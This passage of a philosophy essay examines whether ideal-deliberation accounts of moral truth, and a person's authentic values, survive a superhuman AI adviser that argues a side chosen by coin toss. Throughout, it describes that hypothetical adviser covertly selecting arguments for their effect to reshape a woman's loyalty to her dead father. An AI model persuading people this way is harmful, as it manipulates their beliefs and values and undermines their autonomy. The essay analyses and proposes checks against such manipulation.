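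It seems that an ideal thinker would reject this rule and weigh all the cases together. The principle would then have a strength of 6 against a combined 12, and would lose whichever case came up first. That would prevent this particular trick, but an arguer could still choose which cases to include. Including every possible case would remove that choice, but the possible cases are endless, and a hundred slight variations on the slander story shouldn't count a hundred times as much as one. Someone has to judge what counts as a separate case, and the facts alone aren't enough to decide it.

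### Fair procedures

Habermas can try to exclude the adviser from ideal deliberation with rules about how people argue. He distinguishes speech that aims at mutual understanding from strategic speech, which aims to get a result from the listener. An adviser that argues for a side chosen by coin flip is speaking strategically, so his rules exclude it. This isn't circular, because a speaker's sincerity doesn't depend on whether its claims are true.

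But a sincere arguer can have the same effect. Suppose the arguer who starts with the promise believes that nobody owes the dead anything, and starts there because that case seems most important to her. She will still lead Ruth to sell. A ban on strategic speech excludes liars and hired advocates, but the order of the cases can still determine the answer.

It is also hard to give everyone equal power to argue. An equal right to speak is little help to a beginner facing an expert, as Adeimantus complained. Equally skilled advocates on each side would help more, but in the orchard debate Ruth still had to make a moral judgement at the end. If all the deliberators were as able as the adviser, perhaps none of them could lead the others to any conclusion it chose. But then we wouldn't know whether they would agree, or on what.

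Ruth's question raises a further problem for Habermas, who requires that everyone a norm might affect be able to agree to it. Her father is dead and can't take part. Choosing whether to have someone speak for him means deciding whether the dead have interests that count, which is part of the question the discussion was supposed to settle.

Brandt excluded persuaders more thoroughly. His cognitive psychotherapy allows only information, and rules out influence by prestige, evaluative language, and rewards or punishments. That would keep the adviser from addressing Ruth directly. Firth's observer doesn't need to talk to anybody either. Procedural rules protect these accounts from an arguer in the ordinary sense, though the information still has to reach the deliberator in some form.

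Yudkowsky wants his procedure to include the ways people would influence one another as they matured, so he can't leave conversation out. He allows the procedure to treat some influences as "not worth extrapolating", such as a search for the most appealing trash television. A coin-tossing adviser would presumably count as another. Deciding which influences to exclude is a value judgement, and he proposes to base it on which parts of themselves people would want the procedure to consider. This should work for blatant manipulation, which most people would reject in advance. It works less well when the order in which a sincere arguer presents cases happens to affect what people conclude, because few people have any view about that.

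### Full information about the arguer

On the accounts of Firth, Brandt and Smith, the deliberator's knowledge can also limit the arguer's power. The facts an ideal Ruth knows would include the adviser's methods, so she would know that it had searched 10,000 arguments and had an equally moving case for the other side. If she also saw everything that followed from her beliefs, Demski's troll couldn't mislead her with selected theorems, and she would notice any invalid step. She would therefore be protected from most of what makes the adviser dangerous to the real Ruth, and this is probably the best reply available to these three accounts.

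However, she can know that the order of the cases influenced her without knowing which order was right. The real Ruth could go back to the opinion she wrote down before talking to the adviser. That is a sensible rule for someone facing an unreliable source but a poor definition of moral truth, because ideal deliberation was meant to improve on people's starting opinions. If ideal deliberators returned to those opinions whenever an arguer could have moved them either way, the Liverpool merchant might go back to approving of the slave trade.

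Full information is also hard to define. David Velleman objected to Brandt in 1988 that a person can represent the same facts in many ways, and that different representations produce different desires. Ruth could picture patients waiting at the new clinic or her father pruning his trees. She may know every fact and still feel differently depending on which picture is more vivid. Brandt asks for an ideally vivid representation, but there may not be a single one. An arguer who can't add any facts could then still influence Ruth by choosing which representation to give her.

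In the 1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati criticised the idea that full information could show what is good for a person. To compare two lives properly, a person seems to need to know what each is like from the inside. Sobel argued that a single mind may not be able to do this. Living one life changes how the next one feels, so the order matters, and if her memory is erased between lives, it is unclear how she could compare them afterwards. Rosati argued that someone who had absorbed all this information might be so different from the actual person that it would be unclear why the informed person's preferences should have any authority.

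In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with light bouncing between tiny mirrors. This "galaxy Joe" can explain the appeal to the ordinary Joe only by comparing it to happiness and abstract jazz. The ordinary Joe would rather have a world of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe tells him would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith doesn't know whether to believe him. Ruth would be in much the same position as she is with the adviser if an ideal version of her told her to sell the orchard for reasons she couldn't follow.

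### Conclusions that no arguer can change

An account could instead count only conclusions that deliberators would reach whoever argued with them:

- A claim is true if ideal deliberators would accept it after hearing any arguer.
- It is false if they would accept its denial after hearing any arguer.
- Otherwise, it is neither true nor false.

The adviser could then no longer make a claim true by arguing for it. In the model with two arguers, "Ruth may sell" would be neither true nor false. This rule fits the views of Firth, who requires all ideal observers to react the same way, and Smith, who requires all fully rational people to converge. It also fits the view of Yudkowsky, who counts only wishes on which people's improved selves cohere.

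But under this rule, a claim isn't true if even one possible arguer could talk ideal deliberators out of it. The claim that poisoning a neighbour's well is wrong might survive, if there is a limit to how convincing any argument for poisoning it can be. We don't know how many other moral claims would survive. On Smith's account, if fully rational people failed to converge, there would be no normative reasons at all.

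In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith says he used to think that metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true, was neutral between the main moral theories. He now thinks that basic metaphysical features of the world favour a form of deontology. If he is right, some moral conclusions have support that no arguer controls. But the argument for his view would still have to convince ideal deliberators, no matter who argued against it.

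The rule also needs a definition of who counts as an arguer. A surgeon who could rewire a brain could make anyone believe anything, so if surgeons counted, no claim would be stable. Carlsmith considers the suggestion that a way of changing someone's mind is less legitimate if it would have worked regardless of its content. This test doesn't rely on a moral standard, and it would exclude the surgeon and probably an adviser that can argue people into anything.

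Carlsmith sees two problems with this test. First, people would have become attached to whatever town they grew up in, yet nobody thinks that makes their attachment illegitimate. Second, some influences work only because of their content. He imagines a novel, free of falsehoods and logical errors, that turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows the novel would convert her still can't tell whether it would brainwash her or show her something. If the novel counts as an argument, some arguer may be able to talk her out of altruism, but a theorist who excludes it because egoism is wrong is relying on a moral standard again.

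For ideal deliberation to define moral truth, deliberators would have to reach the same conclusion by every acceptable route. This is a much stricter test than whether a conclusion is stable once someone has reached it, but stability isn't enough. In the model, each version of Ruth ends up with a view that neither case can change, and each could approve of how she got there. Carlsmith points out that this sort of self-approval is too easy to produce. Someone who brainwashed a person into caring only about paperclips could also make her grateful for it.

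### Accepting that some questions have no answer

Some theorists may accept that certain moral questions have no single answer, and Street's account fits this view best. On that account, Ruth's reasons depend on what follows from her values and the facts, not on what she would say at the end of a long conversation. An arguer can hide this from Ruth but can't change it by convincing her of something else. If her values imply that she must keep the orchard, she was mistaken when the adviser persuaded her to sell. If her values don't settle the matter, there may be no fact about it for the adviser to misrepresent.

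The adviser could still change Ruth's values, and different things would then follow from them. Someone defending an account like Street's would need to specify whether Ruth's reasons depend on her values before the conversations or after them. There is also the question of whether the new values are really her own. Street also accepts that, on this account, an ideally coherent Caligula who values torturing people for fun could have a reason to do it. The merchant's approval of the slave trade might follow from his values too, though he would probably have to care very little about the people on his ships.

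This problem is less serious for Rawls than for the others, because he didn't define truth by reflective equilibrium. On his view, two people, or two versions of Ruth, may reach different equilibria without both conclusions being true. But if someone could easily have led Ruth to an equally stable opposite view, the equilibrium she reached gives her less justification for the view she holds.

Yudkowsky's proposal also allows for gaps. Arbital says that if people's improved selves agree that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the first and leave the second alone. It also considers someone who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could work out what she would ask for after learning that her preferences were circular. But if her answer varied wildly with how someone explained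 this, the helper should use a simpler method, such as letting her choose among all three at once. A similar rule would be sensible for moral questions, because more explanation isn't a good way to settle a question when the answer depends on who explains it.

Yudkowsky also suggested being more cautious about following the recommendations of distant versions of ourselves than about heeding their warnings. If those versions would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we couldn't understand, we may not have a good reason to fill our lives with it, but we would have a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have. In the same essay, he demoted such rules to possible additions to his proposal. He also acknowledged that different starting definitions of what people want might lead to different final ones, each consistent by its own standard.

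Carlsmith tolerates a lot of indeterminacy. He doubts that any plausible idealized version of himself would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so doing that would be a mistake for him even if those versions disagreed about much else. Where they disagree, he thinks he has to partly create his values by choosing, because no hypothetical self can make the choice for him.

This is believable about pizza, and perhaps about careers. It is harder to accept about the orchard, because Ruth wants to know whether she would be wronging her father, and choosing an answer doesn't seem to settle that. It would be much worse if the question of whether slavery is wrong had no answer, just because some arguer could lead informed and consistent people to approve of it.

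### Why ideal conditions should matter

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) asks why theorists who base moral facts on people's responses should prefer ideal responses to actual ones. Ideal conditions usually make our beliefs more likely to match facts that don't depend on what we believe. For example, someone who reads an accurate clock in good light is more likely to be right about the time. A theorist who thinks people's responses create the moral facts can't justify ideal conditions in this way. If she adds them only because actual responses give implausible results, the addition is ad hoc.

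The same difficulty affects a comparison on Arbital between moral and scientific disagreement. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can sensibly agree on an experimental method to settle it, because the electron has a mass to measure. If extrapolation creates the moral truth rather than measuring it, agreeing on a method is more like agreeing to draw lots. Drawing lots can be a fair way to decide what a powerful AI should do, so this objection counts against Yudkowsky's idea as a definition of what is right more than as a policy.

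Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies to Enoch by starting from ordinary cases of ignorance. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be unhappy, so getting what she wants wouldn't benefit her. We can explain why information matters here without assuming an independent fact about value, because she wants the marriage she imagines and would get a different one. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch again challenges theorists who base normative facts on responses but rarely let all actual responses count. Dale Dorsey thinks both critics and defenders have missed how different the roles of idealization can be in such theories.

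Sobel's case is a good reason to correct Ruth's factual mistakes, and so to exclude an adviser that lies about where the clinic could go. But if an adviser tells her every relevant truth in an order it has chosen, she isn't imagining anything incorrectly, so the case gives no reason to exclude that adviser.

Some philosophers defend idealization by comparing values with colours. A cloth is red if it looks red to normal viewers in daylight, however it looks under coloured lamps. We can say what daylight is without first knowing which cloths are red. An ideal-deliberation account needs a similar condition for moral argument, one that we can describe without moral terms and that gives the same result whoever is arguing. Honesty, equal skill and full information all help, but in the model they still leave two possible results.

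### The realist alternative

Moral realists such as Enoch think that moral claims are true or false regardless of what anyone would accept, even under ideal conditions. On this view, the adviser could convince every ideal deliberator that Ruth may sell, and they could all still be wrong. Realists also have a simple reason to exclude the adviser from good deliberation, since it makes people's beliefs less likely to match the moral facts.

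Realists have difficulty explaining how anyone could know those facts. At least one of the two ideal versions of Ruth must be wrong about the promise. But a version who is wrong still knows all the non-moral facts and has made no mistake in logic, and she may have no way to find out that she is wrong.

Street raises a more general form of this problem in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argues that evolution strongly influenced what people value, because some values helped their ancestors survive and have children. If moral facts don't depend on what people value, it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had led people towards the right values. Enoch replies that survival is at least somewhat good, so evolution would have led people to value something that really is good. This could explain why their moral beliefs are often roughly right. But the reply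 assumes a moral truth to explain how people know moral truths, so it is unlikely to reassure anyone who doubts that they know any.

Other realists compare ethics with mathematics, where people seem to know things about numbers without observing them. The comparison shows that not all knowledge comes from observation, but it is less helpful against a superhuman arguer, because mathematicians can often check each other's proofs even when they don't trust each other. In the case of the slandered dead man, Ruth can check the arguer's conclusion only against her own judgement and other people's, all of which a skilled arguer may be able to influence.

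A realist can still say that Ruth knows some moral truths, such as that she may not poison her neighbour's well, and that she doesn't need to answer every clever argument to keep knowing them. This seems plausible, but she isn't similarly certain about the promise. If the realist is right, the question of what she owes her father has an answer, but she may never be able to know it.

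## Whether values reached this way are a person's own

Even if the adviser is right that Ruth may sell the orchard, she could still wonder whether her new conviction is her own or something the adviser did to her. Philosophers call a value authentic if it is a person's own, whether or not it is correct. If a hypnotist had made the Liverpool merchant hate the slave trade overnight, the merchant would have had a correct value that wasn't his own. A neighbour who concluded, after years of thinking about honour, that he had to fight a duel over an insult would have had a mistaken value that was still authentic.

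Other things sometimes matter more than authenticity. The people on the merchant's ships would have been far better off if someone had hypnotised him. But authenticity matters to Ruth because she wants to decide for herself what she owes her father.

Whether her new values are her own depends on the details of her case. The adviser told her no lies and made no threats, and every step of its argument looked valid to her. The argument changed what she cares about as well as what she believes. She used to want to keep faith with her father for its own sake, and now that wish seems to her like a superstition she has outgrown. She fully endorses the change. To make the case as hard as possible, suppose also that the adviser chose its side by tossing a coin and could instead have left her just as devoted to the promise.

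### Endorsing one's own desires

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that being a person means having desires about which desires to act on. He compared two drug addicts, one who wants to be free of his craving and another who is glad of it and would try to renew it if it faded. Both take the drug, but only the second acts on a desire he has made his own. Gerald Dworkin gave a similar account of autonomy, which means governing oneself by one's own values. In *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman (1991) notes that the two accounts have essentially the same parts and problems.

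Their approach would work well if the adviser had changed only what Ruth wanted to do. She would then be ashamed of wanting the buyer's money, so the desire would be alien to her. But the adviser also changed what she wants to want. She is glad that the promise no longer moves her, as someone might be glad to have got over a phobia, so on Frankfurt's account her wish to sell is her own. If the coin had landed the other way, she would have been proud of wanting to keep the orchard, and that wish would have been her own too.

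Looking for a still higher desire doesn't help, because the adviser can argue about that one too. Frankfurt later suggested that the series ends when a person commits herself to a desire wholeheartedly, but the adviser can bring Ruth to do that as well. Frankfurt was willing to accept results like this. He thought it made no difference how people came by the desires they identify with, since circumstances beyond our control shape all of us.

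Others have judged whether a person's desires are authentic by how well they fit together. Christman replies that someone could manipulate a person into a perfectly coherent set of desires, or even a coherent life.

In Dworkin's early account, a person must identify with her desires, and that identification must have what he called procedural independence, meaning that nobody produced it by a method such as hypnosis. To apply this condition, we have to distinguish influences that undermine a person's reflection from those that improve it, and we don't yet know which kind the adviser is. We can't tell from Ruth's present state of mind, because she would be just as satisfied either way.

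### Looking back at how a value developed

Christman therefore looks at a desire's history. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire, which amount to this:

- She didn't resist the desire's development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention.
- Her lack of resistance wasn't due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
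- Her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Ruth probably meets the third condition, since Christman asks only that people avoid obvious inconsistencies. Whether she meets the second is less clear. The adviser didn't exhaust or drug her, and she has never reflected so much in her life, but the adviser may have led her reflection away from the considerations that would have stopped her.

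The first condition gives a more definite answer. Ruth paid attention to the argument but not to how the adviser chose it. If she had seen the coin land before the first conversation, and had known that it would decide her deepest loyalty, she would almost certainly have resisted. On this reading, her new value isn't her own. This seems right to me, and it depends on how Ruth would have reacted before the adviser spoke to her, which the adviser can't change.

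It matters that we ask about the earlier Ruth. If someone tells the present Ruth about the coin, she may say she was lucky, because otherwise she would still be controlled by her father's wishes. The Ruth who heard the opposite case would say she was lucky too. Christman saw this problem in Robert Young's similar proposal that a desire is a person's own if she still identifies with it after learning where it came from. Severe enough conditioning could make her identify with the desire even then. The adviser could do the same with an argument.

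But the earlier Ruth isn't an ideal judge. A devout teenager who learned that university would end his faith might refuse to go, yet ten years later his doubts could be as much his own as anything he believes. If his earlier self could veto every change he would have disliked, he could never outgrow a narrow upbringing. It also matters whether Ruth would have resisted any change of mind about the promise or only one that depended on a coin, because the second objection is a much better reason to think that the new value isn't hers.

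The test also requires a lot of knowledge. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman acknowledges that accounts like his seem to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. Ruth would need to understand both herself and the adviser. Christman has since stopped requiring that people identify with their desires, and now requires only that they not feel alienated from them on reflection. In *Autonomous by Default*, Quante (2013) argues against this change. The weaker requirement would make the adviser's work slightly easier, since the adviser would only have to leave Ruth untroubled.

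### Brainwashing without bypassing

Mele's best-known example, from a 1995 book, involves two philosophers. Ann works extremely hard and has developed her devotion to philosophy over many years. Beth is just as talented but has other interests. Their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly study Ann and give Beth the same values overnight, erasing any of hers that compete with them. When Beth wakes up, she reflects on her new devotion and endorses it completely. Mele thinks that only Ann's devotion is autonomous, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to assess and control her own values. *Autonomy and History* (Weimer 2014) describes it as a common view that a desire is autonomous only if it has the right sort of history.

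The adviser didn't bypass Ruth's abilities in this way. She thought about its premises, raised objections and took a week to reconsider. But she would have accepted either value, so her abilities didn't affect which one she ended up with and gave her no protection against a bad one.

An account based only on bypassing therefore leaves out what is troubling about the adviser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes Massimo Renzo's alternative, on which manipulators use a person's rational capacities to stop her from responding properly to her reasons. The entry also distinguishes the global manipulation in examples like Beth's, which reprograms most of a person's mind by extraordinary means, from ordinary tactics like flattery and guilt trips. The adviser falls between the two because it uses only conversation but has a degree of control that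 philosophers usually attribute only to brain surgeons in thought experiments.

Derk Pereboom uses manipulation cases to reach a more radical conclusion. He imagines a man called Plum who commits a murder for selfish reasons that he fully endorses. In the first version, neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning as he goes along. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life, and in the third, his community trained him strictly as a child. In the last, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom thinks that Plum isn't responsible in the first version and that no difference between one version and the next is enough to make him responsible, so the ordinary Plum isn't responsible either. Some critics start instead with the ordinary Plum, who seems responsible, and conclude that the manipulated one may be responsible too.

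Pereboom is writing about moral responsibility rather than authenticity, but we can construct a similar series for Ruth. It might start with an adviser that tosses a coin, then move to one that argues for what it believes, then to an unusually persuasive friend, and then to the father who taught her to keep promises. If nothing important changes between these cases, then either the value the adviser gave her is her own or the one her father gave her is not.

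### Whether giving reasons is always respectful

Many people would say that the adviser differs from a brainwasher because it gave Ruth reasons. Todd (2013) notes in *Manipulation* that manipulation seems morally problematic in ways that rational persuasion does not. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, treats offering people reasons on moral matters as an essential way of recognising that they are rational. Someone who gives Ruth reasons leaves her free to reject them, unlike someone who threatens or drugs her.

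Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving reasons can nevertheless be disrespectful. It can be paternalistic if the speaker does so because he distrusts the other person's ability to decide, conveys this distrust, and intrudes on a matter that is hers to settle. Suppose Ruth's brother had explained what she should do about the orchard as soon as the buyer called. His reasons might have been excellent, but he would have taken away her chance to find them herself.

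Tsai's critics disagree about what is wrong in such cases. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a reply to Tsai, argues that the wrong is acting against the person's will. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is ever paternalistic, it is because it interferes with someone's inquiry for the sake of her own beliefs. In *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (2017), Cholbi also argues that paternalism is wrong because it fails to respect a person's rational will, which paternalists replace with their own supposedly better judgement about her ends.

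None of these objections clearly applies to Ruth's adviser. It didn't intrude, because she asked for the conversations. It tossed a coin, so it wasn't acting out of distrust or substituting its judgement for hers, and it may not have had a judgement about the orchard at all. Tsai shows that giving reasons isn't always respectful, but we need a different explanation of what went wrong here.

The explanation can't just be that the adviser knew what Ruth would conclude. A maths teacher who shows a class that 91 is 7 × 13 knows that every pupil will conclude it isn't prime, and their conclusion is still their own. But the teacher couldn't have made them all conclude that 91 is prime. Offering people reasons respects them because they can reject bad ones. Ruth couldn't reject the adviser's bad reasons, so being left to decide gave her much less than it would give most people. Claudia Mills, quoted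 in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that a manipulator treats reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". This describes an adviser that picks its side first and then looks for whatever will persuade.

An arguer may also treat an audience badly while giving only good reasons. Thomas Mitchell argues that a speaker who chooses which people see which arguments is liable to mislead them, even using only rational persuasion. If the adviser gave Ruth only the case for selling the orchard and her brother only the case for keeping it, each would have a false impression of the balance of reasons.

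### What would count as manipulation

Calling the adviser manipulative would ordinarily suggest that Ruth's new value isn't really hers, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulating someone means trying to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. In his view, beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and a person should pay most attention to what is most relevant. His more recent Mistake Account treats manipulation as influence that works by getting people to make mistakes.

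This approach easily explains why flattery and guilt trips are manipulative, but it has trouble with the coin case. On one version, manipulation depends on whether the adviser thinks it is leading someone away from the ideals. An adviser with no opinion about promises to the dead doesn't think so, and therefore doesn't count as manipulative. On another version, manipulation depends on whether the adviser actually leads someone away from them. Then, if it is in fact permissible for Ruth to sell, an adviser that persuaded her to sell might not have manipulated her, but it would have done so if the coin had landed the other way, even though it would have treated her identically. This version makes authenticity depend on the moral truth, and the two are supposed to be separate.

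In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence, which a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they say that the deeper harm of online manipulation is to people's autonomy. The usual objection to their definition is that nagging and peer pressure are manipulative but obvious. Ruth's case is difficult for a different reason, which is that the adviser's influence was only partly hidden. She knew all along that it was trying to persuade her, but not that it had searched for the points she would miss. On this definition, it probably did manipulate her.

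The adviser could avoid the charge by being open. It might tell Ruth at the start that it tossed a coin, that it will begin by talking about debts because she responds well to that, and that most people like her end up agreeing. She might even trust it more for its frankness. But if she still could see nothing wrong with any step, the influence would be less hidden without being much easier to resist.

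Both approaches also leave it unclear whether an AI system without intentions can manipulate anybody. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that definitions based on trickery fit poorly when the AI system is itself the source of the influence, because people generally think such systems lack intentions. Michael Klenk's account avoids part of this problem. He thinks manipulators are negligent because they influence people without caring whether their method reveals reasons to those people. An adviser that chooses arguments only for their effect fits this description whether or not it has intentions.

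Tarsney (2024) argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than we usually apply to people. He calls a statement manipulative if it leads people away from choices they would endorse under semi-ideal conditions (roughly, with the relevant information and enough time to think). This definition doesn't depend on what the system intends, and people can apply it without knowing the moral truth. Ruth could also get some idea of whether it applies to her case by reading the best case on both sides and taking her time.

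Tarsney's test is probably the most useful of these in practice, though it works least well on the strongest advisers. In the model with two arguers, the order of the cases decided which view a fully informed Ruth would accept. If she could also end up with either view under semi-ideal conditions, then by this test the adviser hasn't led her away from anything and so hasn't manipulated her, even though its coin decided which view she accepted.

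The adviser can most easily pass tests that depend on how Ruth feels afterwards. It can't as easily get around tests that depend on the moral truth, on what she would have said beforehand, or on how it chose its argument. But Ruth would have trouble applying these tests herself, since she doesn't know the moral truth and may not clearly remember what she used to think. Other people would have to help by keeping a record of her old views or inspecting the adviser.

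### Parents, teachers and great books

Ruth's old conviction also came from unequal influence. When she was too young to argue, her father taught her that people keep their promises, and he turned out to benefit from it. Teachers are usually better at arguing than their pupils, and a great novel can change what a reader cares about without giving her any way to reply. As Christman says, no person is self-made. If unequal influence were enough to make a value inauthentic, nobody would have values of their own.

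This is the strongest reason for thinking that Ruth's new value is hers. Parents act out of love and the adviser doesn't, but that difference doesn't weaken the argument, because intentions don't determine whether a value is authentic. A loving father might use hypnosis to give his child a value, and his love wouldn't make it the child's own. Bad intentions, or none, don't make a value inauthentic either. Someone may come to care less about money because of an illness, and nobody would say that her new priorities aren't hers.

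The fact that some influence is unavoidable also doesn't make the adviser's influence acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges, which are subtle ways of steering people's choices, with the example of a man on a crowded train. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival job candidate out of the door.

The ability to produce either result is a more promising difference, and we can roughly quantify it. Suppose a teacher discusses promises to the dead with many students and tosses a coin each time to decide which side to take. Of the students who heard the case for letting such promises lapse, 60% now believe they may lapse, as do 40% of those who heard the opposite case. The coin then explains only 4% of the variation in what the students believe. The rest comes from other things, including the experience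 and values they brought with them. If the adviser's figures were 99% and 1%, its coin would explain about 96% of the variation, and hardly anything about what Ruth now values would be due to her.

But parents can have a similar degree of control. If two hospitals had swapped a pair of babies, one from a devout Catholic family and one from a devout Hindu family, each child would very probably have grown up with the other's religion. So control can't be the whole difference. Another difference is that a young child has to get her first values from somebody, while Ruth already had a conviction of her own, which had lasted for ten years, and the adviser replaced it.

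The power to produce either result may also not matter if nobody uses it. Frankfurt imagined a man who decides to do something for his own reasons, unaware that someone was standing by to force him if he had decided otherwise. The bystander never acts, so the decision seems to be the man's own. Likewise, if an honest adviser told Ruth the reasons that had convinced it, and she accepted them because they were good, its unused ability to argue the other side wouldn't make her value any less hers. In the coin-toss case, the adviser did use its power, and which value she got didn't depend on reasons or on anything about her.

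People also have more chance to answer back to a parent or a novel than to the adviser, especially over a lifetime. Ruth's father could make her repeat that people keep promises, but he couldn't prepare a reply to everything she would ever think of. As she grew up, she met people who broke promises for good reasons, and she could have rejected his view, as plenty of children do. A novel can't reply to a reader's objections or adapt to her. Every reader gets the same text, so critics can point out its tricks, and she can put it down and read another. The adviser changes its case whenever she objects, and it has an answer ready for whatever she thinks of next.

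The number of people an adviser talks to matters for the same reason. A persuasive teacher affects a few hundred people, who then go home to families who disagree with him. If the whole district consulted the same adviser, everyone Ruth could argue with would already have heard its case.

These differences are matters of degree, and some upbringings do badly on them. Parents who isolate their children and train them to distrust any objection leave them with values that are less their own than Ruth's old conviction was. Some teachers, by contrast, try to make their pupils better at disagreeing with them. An adviser could do that too, but it would have to give up some control over what the people it advises come to believe.

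### Values that a person sets out to acquire

So far Ruth has only had a value change happen to her. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes people who work to acquire a value they don't yet fully grasp. A student might take a class in classical music because she suspects there is more in it than she can hear. She can't yet give the best reason for listening, because she would have to love the music already to understand that reason. She may have to bribe herself to stay awake during symphonies. But she knows her present reasons are inadequate and expects to find better ones. Callard thinks this effort makes people partly responsible for the values they end up with.

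This helps with a problem in Christman's account. The student doesn't endorse the value at the start, because she doesn't have it yet, but she does endorse the attempt to learn it. Even if her music teacher has enormous influence over her, her eventual love of Brahms can still be her own achievement.

When Ruth asked about the orchard, she only wanted to know whether she could sell it. She wasn't aspiring to anything, and she came away without a loyalty she had never thought of giving up. Suppose instead she had felt for years that she was keeping the promise out of guilt, and wanted to learn to honour her father without being afraid of him. If the adviser had helped her do that, the change would have been much more her own, even if it led her to sell.

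The adviser could still abuse this by convincing Ruth that she had always been trying to outgrow her loyalty, and she might then remember her life that way. Even a real aspiration may be vague enough for the adviser to steer, because someone who doesn't yet grasp a value can't easily tell whether her guide is leading her towards it. The music student has some protection, since she can listen to the music without her teacher and hear whether there is anything of value in it. Ruth would need a similar check, such as looking after the orchard for a season or talking to people who have kept difficult promises to the dead.

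### Reflecting with such an adviser

These theories suggest conditions under which Ruth could talk to the adviser and still end up with values of her own. One is that she consents in advance. Before the first conversation, somebody other than the adviser should tell her that it can argue either side successfully, and she should decide whether she wants it to discuss her loyalty to her father at all. Christman allows that a person could autonomously want her choices formed by almost any process. But consenting to a process doesn't make every result equally hers. If Ruth agreed to let a coin decide what she would love, she would have chosen the gamble but played very little part in forming the love. She should therefore also require the adviser to say what it believes and to argue only for that, with some outside check that it does. Tsai's concern about intrusion is a reason for the adviser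 to wait until she has thought the question through alone.

She also needs time without the adviser, which can make a value more her own as well as help her check whether the conclusion is true. She can try living by the value, see how it fits with the rest of what she cares about, and let other people influence her too. Researchers could test how well this works by having an adviser argue to each of many people for a side chosen by coin toss, then following them over time. If 99% of one group and 1% of the other favoured selling at first, but 60% and 40% did a year later, the share of the variation in their views explained by the coin would have fallen from 96% to 4%. Much of the effect of existing systems fades within months, which gives some grounds for optimism, but the effects of Ruth's adviser may last longer.

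Several independent advisers, not copies of one system, would keep any one of them from controlling the result. If they were equally skilled and took different sides, her own values would be more likely to decide the result. But so would accidents, such as which adviser spoke last, so she should hear them more than once and in different orders.

Finally, Ruth needs a way back to her old view, though she doesn't have to take it. The record she makes before the first conversation should cover what she cares about and why, as well as what she believes. She should stay close to people who share her old loyalty. She should be able to stop the conversations without winning an argument about it, and her brother should be able to stop them for her. If she has had all this and still wants to sell a year later, the wish is probably about as much her own as the respect for promises that her father taught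 her.
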